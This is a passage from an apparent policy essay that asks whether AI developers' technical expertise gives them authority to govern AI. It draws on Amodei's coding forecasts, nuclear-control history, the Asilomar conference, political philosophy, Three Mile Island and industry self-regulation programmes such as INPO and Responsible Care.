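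Estimates for the wider world of programming depend on how researchers count, but the two here are both far below 90%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses a classifier trained to tell human code from AI code, and estimates that AI wrote over 30% of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts contributions that can be traced to AI agents, and in one group of projects these rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. That method misses code that people generate with AI and submit under their own names.

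The forecast was much more accurate inside Anthropic, though still late. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimates that AI wrote about 50% of merged code company-wide that autumn. Merged code is code that staff have accepted into a shared codebase. The share would have been close to 90% only if it included miscellaneous code such as single-use scripts.

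Anthropic's later figures are higher but still hard to compare. In January 2026 a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% for the whole company, while Boris Cherny, who leads its Claude Code product, said "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). That was still short of "essentially all", two months after the second deadline. In October 2026 LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cited a figure of 90% from the company's stock-market filing.

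Amodei was roughly a year too early about his own company, which roughly fits Todd's rule of thumb, but he was right about the direction and the scale. Claude's share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, so anyone who dismissed the forecast as hype and planned for little change at Anthropic would have been more wrong than someone who believed it.

His account of the present was less reliable than his forecast. He had better access to Anthropic's records than any outsider, but he gave a figure that Redwood Research thinks was far too high, when he had an interest in his forecast having been right. Redwood Research concludes that his off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust, while precise claims in Anthropic's system cards are more credible because they go through more checks. A legislator who hears a forecast like this one should ask how the company will measure the result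 and where it will publish the number.

Amodei also had some influence over the outcome. Anthropic's engineers used Claude heavily, partly to test it and learn how to get the most from it. Such use can raise the share of code written by AI much more than it raises useful output. Developers can also influence benchmark scores by training their models for a particular test. When a company hits its own target, that may therefore reflect its effort to reach the target more than its skill at forecasting.

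### The certainty trough

Engineers and executives at the same company can differ widely in how sure they are of its technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew the weak points in the evidence and were moderately uncertain. The most certain people were committed to the missile programme and used the figures but had not produced them. Opponents, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the most uncertain. Critics pointed out that test missiles flew across the Pacific, whereas in a war they would fly over the Arctic.

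MacKenzie drew a curve of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. The curve dips in the middle, and he called the dip the certainty trough.

The space shuttle offers a partial test. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

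The engineers and managers fit the first two positions on MacKenzie's curve. Feynman's comparison included no opponents of the shuttle, so it doesn't test the third. He also gathered many of his estimates after the accident, when pessimistic estimates were easier to give. He described a range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, not to build the shuttle. The officer had counted the failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and arrived at a risk of about 1 in 100, close to the engineers' figure.

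In AI, a researcher who runs safety tests would be in the same position as the shuttle engineers, because she has seen which results were borderline and which tests broke. A chief executive who reads summaries of her work and has staked the company on the product is closer to the trough. Amodei's remarks to Benioff fit that pattern, but other evidence does not. An Anthropic employee also claimed the 90% figure in public, so staff were not always more careful than their boss. And Amodei, a former researcher, can sound uncertain. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was only 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years.

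A regulator could end up almost anywhere on the curve. An official who has approved a model based on the company's report is now a committed user of someone else's knowledge, and MacKenzie found the most certainty among such users. An official who distrusts the whole industry is in the position of the bomber supporters. Officials can get closer to the engineers' view by running tests themselves, or by questioning the people who ran the company's tests instead of only the chief executive.

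The curve describes people's confidence, and confident people are sometimes right. Company leaders were more confident than most AI researchers that progress would be fast, and events have supported their view. The shuttle managers, however, were confident that their machine was safe. An AI executive could be right about how quickly models will improve and still be as wrong about the danger as those managers were.

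### Predicting abilities and predicting harm

Forecasters have found the effects of AI harder to predict than its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the true figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and around 0.6% did. The median forecaster saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did.

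The best insider forecast also concerned biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had already crossed an important threshold for biological risk that most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed had not expected before 2030. In Senate testimony in July 2023, Amodei had warned that a similar danger might be two to three years away. The two thresholds are not identical, but his timing was much better than theirs. His forecast drew on both inside access and outside knowledge, because his company had worked with outside biosecurity experts.

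Even so, predicting that a model could help an attacker is different from predicting an attack. The experts and top forecasters in the institute's study estimated that recent AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check that estimate soon. Short-term accuracy doesn't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to believe either, because in its 2022 tournament the institute found almost no correlation between how well people forecast the near future and how much long-term risk they saw.

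Programming shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Amodei forecast how much code AI would write, which is a separate question from how that code would affect the companies using it. A regulator worried about faulty software in hospitals, for example, would have needed a forecast of the bugs. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. Individual developers got more done, but over the same period code review time, bugs per developer and the rate of incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

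The effect of a rule is even harder to forecast, because it is the difference between what happens with the rule and what would have happened without it, and we can observe only one of the two. If Congress licensed frontier models and no disaster followed, supporters would credit the licences and opponents would say there had been no danger. A chief executive who had correctly predicted every benchmark score for three years would have no special authority to settle that argument.

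## Whether makers of a technology are qualified to govern it

In 1945 and 1946, physicists tried to say how the world should govern the atomic bomb, which they had only just learned to make. Biologists did the same for gene splicing, also newly developed, in 1974 and 1975. Both groups understood their technology far better than any official did, so their records are a good test of the transfer premise, which holds that understanding a technology means knowing how to govern it.

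### The atomic scientists' forecast

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, a group of scientists in Chicago sent the US Secretary of War a report on the political consequences of the bomb. They worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and the physicist James Franck chaired their committee. They wrote in the Franck Report (1945) that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but they gave their views because they knew of a grave danger that most people were unaware of.

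The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, unless governments agreed on international control. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. It argued that secrecy would not help for long, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and surely had some of its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

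General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made a worse forecast than the Chicago scientists with at least as much inside information. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's history of early plans to control the bomb, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he thought Soviet ore was too poor and Soviet industry too backward to produce a bomb quickly. As late as 1948 he wrote that Russians used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. A president who decided to trust the insiders would still have had to choose between Groves and the Chicago scientists.

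The scientists were also somewhat lucky in their estimate of the timing. They had assumed that Soviet physicists would repeat the American work by themselves, but spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviets a good deal of help.

Their reading of Soviet politics was much weaker. They believed every great power would want an agreement, and that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent one. They wrote that Russia would "shudder" at the possible destruction of Moscow and Leningrad. According to the historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects much, and after August 1945 he was unlikely to accept any form of international control.

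The scientists recognized some of the limits of their knowledge. They sketched two ways of controlling the bomb, rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined, but wrote that the problem needed study by statesmen and international lawyers. They closed by recommending that American policy aim above all at an agreement on effective international control (quoted in Vaynman 2005).

### The same physics and the opposite advice

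The Chicago group also argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a surprise attack would horrify the world and make other countries doubt that America wanted such weapons abolished.

Five days later, four other Manhattan Project physicists gave the opposite advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, a civilian body that advised the government on the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the last paragraph, they disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political,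 social, and military problems" that atomic power would bring.

The disclaimer covers most of what the panel had just advised. For a demonstration to end the war, the bomb had to explode, and Japan's leaders had to surrender after seeing it. The panel could judge whether the bomb would explode better than almost anyone, but they had no special knowledge of the Japanese cabinet. The Chicago scientists were guessing too when they predicted how foreign governments and the American public would react. Both groups knew how the bomb worked, but physics could not settle their disagreement about whether using it would make a lasting peace more likely.

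The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information. The committee wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The panel had also advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand and asking how they might all cooperate. The committee suggested only that President Truman mention a new weapon at the coming Potsdam conference. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman avoided telling the Soviets clearly when he was there. So the officials accepted the physicists' opinion of how Japan would react and weakened their advice on diplomacy, although the physicists had claimed no competence in either subject.

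The panel soon addressed such questions despite its earlier modesty. The Interim Committee wanted a report on future atomic research, but on 17 August the same four men also offered their views on national security, in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945).

### A control plan built on uranium

Inside knowledge counted for more in the most detailed American plan for controlling the bomb. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government body that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, and Harry Winne and Charles Thomas were vice-presidents of General Electric and the chemical company Monsanto. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The five worked almost full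 time for seven weeks, toured the bomb plants and consulted scientists, engineers and geologists. They published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The board first considered, and unanimously rejected, relying solely on countries' promises not to build bombs and on inspectors to check them. Peaceful atomic energy and bomb-making share most steps, so an inspector at a working plant would have to establish what its owner intended to do with the product. Inspectors would also need to know as much about the plant as its operators did. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and the board doubted that able engineers would want such dreary work. Foreign inspectors who questioned citizens and pried into industrial secrets would cause constant friction,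 in America as much as anywhere.

The board based its solution on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process, so anyone who controlled the world's uranium would control the bomb. The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every refinery, enrichment plant and large reactor capable of producing bomb material. Nobody would then have to guess at intentions, because if anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a violation and a warning.

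| Part of the plan | Knowledge it needed | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb without uranium | Nuclear physics | Correct |
| Rich ore is scarce enough to control | Geology | By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant, and control of the mines was no longer workable |
| Additives can make reactor fuel useless for bombs | Nuclear physics and engineering | Other scientists soon qualified the idea, and it later proved unsound |
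| Inspection alone will not stop countries from diverting fuel | Engineering, management and diplomacy | Partly borne out, since India, Pakistan and others received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons |
| Rival governments will accept international ownership | Politics | The board left this to negotiators, who failed |

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that nobody could have drawn up this plan without a scientist. Oppenheimer taught the other members how atomic energy worked and then led the drafting. Zaidi and Dafoe also say the others knew very little about the subject, but this understates the knowledge of Thomas, who had been the Manhattan Project's general chemical adviser. But Oppenheimer could not have produced the plan from his knowledge of physics alone. The case against relying on inspectors rested mainly on what the board called political, social and organizational problems,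 and its other members had spent their careers running large organizations.

The board also thought that people without technical training could check its reasoning. Its five members had begun far apart but agreed on the essentials after a month of study, and they were confident that other laymen could repeat the process with suitable help from experts. The understanding gained this way is close to what Collins and Evans later called interactional expertise. Officials who never went through such a process could be badly wrong about basic facts. In January 1946 American military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven.

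The plan's most embarrassing technical problem came from "denaturing", Oppenheimer's suggestion to mix uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element so that it would still work in a power station but not in a bomb. If this worked, the new authority could safely leave many reactors under national control. The report admitted that a country could remove the added material with a large effort.

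Twelve days after publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, explained the limits in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had such a plant. Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have foreseen the weakness. Laymen would have struggled to find it because the technical details were secret, and it was other insiders who publicly corrected the impression an insider had given.

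### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and changed it considerably. His version threatened violators with swift punishment that neither the Soviet Union nor any other permanent member of the Security Council could veto. It also returned much of the mining to private companies and began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while America kept its bombs until late in the process.

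Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining assets were their uranium deposits and their scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before America gave anything up. Wallace and others also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the rest could respond however they liked, even with war, whatever the Security Council said. Baruch would not compromise. The Soviet Union countered with a plan under which America would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other members understood as a veto.

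The original plan would probably have failed even if a financier had not overruled the physicists. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and saw no reason to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that Oppenheimer himself came to see the failure as predictable and called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

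Diplomats thought the scientists were naive. George Kennan, a leading State Department expert on the Soviet Union, compared their political innocence to that of six-year-olds. Yet Kennan also thought that diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow or stop the Soviet bomb, and the scientists' forecast proved better than his. Each side was most reliable on its own subject. But the scientists had little chance to correct the diplomats because they were not in Truman's inner circle. Oppenheimer had spoiled his own chances by confessing to Truman that he had blood on his hands, and Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist".

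### What the biologists agreed at Asilomar

The biologists had an easier task because they were mostly making rules for themselves. By 1974 they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

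The signers admitted that the dangers were possible, not demonstrated, and that the moratorium would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested. But everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers, policymakers and journalists. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out four levels of precaution.

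| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism more dangerous or harder to treat | Laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
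| Moderate | Work with a real chance of creating a harmful organism, such as copying random pieces of primate DNA | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria proven unable to spread |

Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

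The meeting's cleverest idea was to breed weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escaped organism would probably die. Biologists thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. A legislature could have ordered locked doors and air filters, but only people who did this kind of research were likely to think of changing the bacterium itself. As with uranium, inside knowledge was most useful when it revealed a physical fact that made the danger easier to control.

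The scientists also admitted a gap in their knowledge. Judging the danger of an escape required experiments on how laboratory bacteria fare in the outside world, and they conceded in their statement that molecular biologists generally do not do such experiments. Those who could make the new organisms would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology to judge how far the organisms would spread.

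### What Asilomar left out

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that people generally regard the meeting as a success. The researchers stopped voluntarily, agreed on rules within months and went back to work. Their guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The epidemics that some people feared never came, but the experiments might have been safe even without the rules.

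The agenda was narrow from the start. The 1974 letter called for a meeting of "involved scientists" to discuss biological hazards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes three working groups that prepared for the meeting, one each on bacterial plasmids (small rings of DNA), animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. No group was devoted to weapons, ethics or ownership.

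Weapons were the most serious omission at Asilomar. Safety cabinets and weakened bacteria can contain an accident, but they don't protect against someone who wants to spread a disease. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in weapons one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting, and links it to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons. The scientists may have thought that governments were already dealing with the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, took effect only a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

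Ethics had been prominent earlier in the decade, when several scientists urged the public to discuss whether people should alter human genes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how that debate faded after Asilomar, as attention moved to accidental releases and to who should regulate the research. Shortly before the Asilomar meeting, Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind the lead organizer, Paul Berg, that scientists had called for a public discussion of the moral, legal and political issues. He wanted answers about that discussion.

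The meeting's statement addresses industry mainly as a risk of larger accidents from larger volumes, and does not discuss who would own the technique or profit from it. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The best defence of the organizers is that a wider agenda might have produced no agreement. Even with the narrow agenda, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed the pause and did not want the meeting to issue any declaration. The biologists also kept mostly to questions they could answer, unlike the Scientific Panel in 1945. But they alone had chosen those questions, so a farmer or a trade unionist might have accepted every containment level and still wanted to discuss patents.

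Asilomar also depended on conditions that the physicists lacked. The biologists who agreed to the rules ran the laboratories that had to follow them, and their main funder could withhold money from anyone who refused. Groups that share a hazard can sometimes police one another in this way, as American nuclear power operators did after 1979. Nobody had similar influence over Stalin. An AI developer is in a position like the biologists' when it sets safety rules for its own laboratory, but more like the physicists' when it advises on relations between the United States and China.

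### Why being right does not make someone the boss

Even perfect advice would not prove the authority premise. The philosopher David Estlund discusses that premise in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he examines the following old argument for rule by the wise.

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than everyone else does.
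3. Those people should therefore rule.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps, but he denies that the third follows from them. It would follow only with the added premise that knowing better gives a person the right to rule, and he calls overlooking this gap the expert/boss fallacy. A structural engineer may see that her neighbour's balcony is about to collapse, but she cannot order him to repair it. A city building inspector could, even if he knew less engineering, because the law gives his office that power.

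Estlund also argues against the missing premise. He thinks a government that forces people to obey needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, so "obey us because we know best" fails that test, even when the speaker does know best. For AI developers, an earlier step in the argument is also doubtful, because knowing how a model behaves is different from knowing the better answers to political questions.

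Jason Brennan makes the strongest objection in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict a defendant on a whim, they wrong him, even though the court appointed them properly. Laws can also take away people's money, freedom or lives, so Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions from those who govern them. On this view, if a legislature that knew nothing about AI banned a useful medical system or allowed a dangerous one, it would wrong the people who suffered as a result. Brennan avoids Estlund's fallacy because he claims only that ignorant people should not be in charge, which is easier to defend than the claim that experts should be.

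But showing that one ruler is unfit does not give another the right to rule. When a jury behaves badly, the defendant gets a new trial with a new jury, and the forensic scientist who testified does not decide the verdict, however well she understands the evidence. If Congress is ignorant about AI, the comparable remedy is to inform it by hiring experts, compelling companies to disclose what they know, and giving officials time to study it. The Acheson-Lilienthal board needed seven weeks to study its subject. Estlund also cares about competence, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make reasonably good decisions.

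Brennan's objection still has some force when there is no time for any of this. If a company discovers a serious danger and no official is ready to act, it would be absurd to wait for permission to be careful. But a company doesn't need authority over other people to hold back its own product.

Releasing a dangerous model is a harder case because Estlund's argument, which concerns people who claim a right to obedience, does not directly apply. A developer could fairly say that it gives the public no orders and only sells a legal product. But a release can expose strangers to risks they never agreed to, such as a cyberattack on their hospital. Owning a model entitles a company to make decisions about it within the law, but it does not follow that the company should decide what the law allows or how much risk those strangers must bear.

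In 1945, the Scientific Panel recognized this distinction between knowing best and owning the decision. Its four physicists gave up both claims, writing that, as scientists, they had "no proprietary rights" over how the country used atomic energy, and then disclaiming special competence.

### What AI leaders concede

Dario Amodei has given up the second of these claims. In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and gave this as one reason he had always supported regulation.

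The admission is significant because Amodei runs one of the few companies in question, but five months later Anthropic still decided by itself who would receive Mythos Preview. Supporting regulation also doesn't settle who should write it. A legislator could accept that nobody elected Amodei and still pass the rules he prefers. In the same month as the interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening legislators with dubious studies so that they would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. LeCun had a stake as well, because Meta released such models.

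Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, went further in October 2025. He thought people like him should spend less time explaining the technology and arguing for their own view of how it might go wrong. He wrote that there "must be more listening to labor groups, social groups, and religious leaders" and that the rest of the world deserved a vote.

Listening and voting would fix different problems. Listening would help with the transfer premise, because a nurses' union knows things about hospital work that nobody at Anthropic does, much as the ecologists knew things that the molecular biologists at Asilomar did not. Clark proposed asking people how they feel and composing "some policy solution" from the answers, but he did not say who would compose it. If Anthropic does, it would be better informed but still in charge, and would be free to change nothing even after nurses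 explained in detail how its models were changing their jobs.

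## What people who ran earlier technologies can teach

People can get to know a technology by inventing it, building it, operating it, regulating it or living with its effects. In older industries, different people usually did each of these.

| Kind of experience | Who had it in nuclear power | Who has it in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Physicists such as Enrico Fermi | Researchers at developers and universities |
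| Building | Reactor manufacturers | Frontier developers |
| Operating | Electricity companies and their control-room staff | Developers, who run the models, and organizations that use them in their work |
| Regulating | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Few people, because most of the laws are new |
| Living with the effects | Plant workers and neighbours | Workers, patients, pupils and victims of misuse |

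Frontier developers have the first two kinds of experience but only a few years of the third, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their operating experience is also partial, because their staff can see how the servers run and what users type, but when a hospital uses a model, the hospital's staff see what happens to the patient.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

American utilities had run commercial reactors for about twenty years when, on 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The trouble began with routine maintenance, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Water probably leaked into the compressed air that worked certain valves, and the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The same fault had occurred at least twice before. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their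 valves shut, in breach of the plant's licence. Two warning lights showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

A relief valve then stuck open and the pressure fell. Emergency cooling came on automatically, as designed. But the operators had learned to keep the water at a certain level, so when they saw it rising, they turned the cooling off. They did not realize their mistake for more than four hours, and by then as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered. Very little radiation escaped, and investigators thought it might cause no cancer deaths.

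President Carter appointed twelve people to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. They included a state governor, a union leader, a sociologist and a woman who lived near the plant, and only a few had a technical background in nuclear energy. The commission concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems", and by people it meant the whole system of manufacturers, utilities and regulators as well as the operators on duty.

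Nuclear engineers had studied in great detail what they considered the worst possible equipment failure, the break of a huge cooling pipe. Such a break leaves people no time to react, so the engineers automated the response. The industry and its regulator had given little attention to combinations of small faults, which are much more common than huge breaks. Small faults develop slowly, so operators have time to help or to make things worse. A safety director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission testified that people had seen the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of the calculations had seemed cautious.

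The builders' knowledge also failed to reach the operators who needed it. MIT Technology Review recounts Kemeny's story of a manufacturer's head of training who was proud of improving the company's courses. His first rule barred engineers from taking part in operator training, because they could not explain things clearly. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

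This is strong evidence against the transfer premise. Reactor designers understood the physics, and most of the equipment worked, but preventing the accident required knowledge of training, warning lights and how companies pass on bad news. The regulator had missed these things too. Its rules had become so long and complicated that companies treated compliance as proof of safety.

Unlike most outsiders, however, the commission's members had a technical staff and could compel witnesses to testify. The sociologist Charles Perrow later argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better training would not prevent every accident, because small faults in such a complex machine sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow and the commission agreed that studying each part separately was not enough. An AI developer could make the engineers' mistake if it tested a model for the worst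 single failure and never watched how hospital staff using it respond to a series of small errors.

### Inspectors from rival power companies

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island warned that technical improvements would not be enough if the same organizations carried them out with the same attitudes. In 1979 the power companies, which ran the reactors but had not designed them, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

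Thirty years later, a presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, INPO then inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, using teams of about 20 people that combined full-time INPO staff with people on loan from the industry. Each inspection took five or six weeks. The loans meant that an experienced operator could look for problems at another company's plant and bring home ideas for her own.

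INPO graded every plant and presented the grades at a conference of the power companies' chief executives, so an executive with a bad plant had to face the people whose businesses it put at risk. The companies also faced financial pressure, because they jointly owned an insurer that based its premiums partly on INPO's ratings. A commenter on Devanney's blog about nuclear power claims that INPO could also threaten to withdraw a plant's certification, which would have cost the owner its insurance. He was recalling a book he could no longer find, so the premiums are better evidence of financial pressure.

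The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because, after Three Mile Island, the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Rees judged the arrangement a surprising success. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil-spill commission also thought an industry's reputation could depend on its worst performer. The commission added, in favour of insiders, that no government body could match the industry's operating knowledge.

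INPO still needed the government behind it. It kept its reports from the public, but it twice shared its findings on a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the regulator closed the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep. Neither INPO nor the regulator noticed that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse before workers there found it in 2002. American plants became safer after 1979, but federal rules and training changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

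Frontier AI companies only partly share a fate. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, competitors' models stayed on sale, so a rival could have gained customers. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that concern about one company can spread to others. A disaster with many deaths would probably spread it much further, but a shared fate improves safety only if companies believe in it before a disaster happens.

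Peer inspection would also be harder in AI. Most power companies had a local monopoly, so they could show a visitor their methods without losing customers. A Google engineer who spent five weeks inside Anthropic would learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but that is far less intrusive than watching a rival's staff at work.

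### A chemical industry programme without penalties

American chemical companies had a motive similar to that of the power companies. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required all its members to join.

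The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company had to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce. Companies also assessed their own progress once a year, without any outside check. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

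King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

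Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Measured against this benchmark, members' emissions also improved more slowly than those of non-members after 1990. A second test compared total emissions before and after the programme began. The table shows the increase in each group's annual rate of improvement after 1990, in percentage points.

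| Unit of comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Individual facilities | 13.1 | 5.7 |

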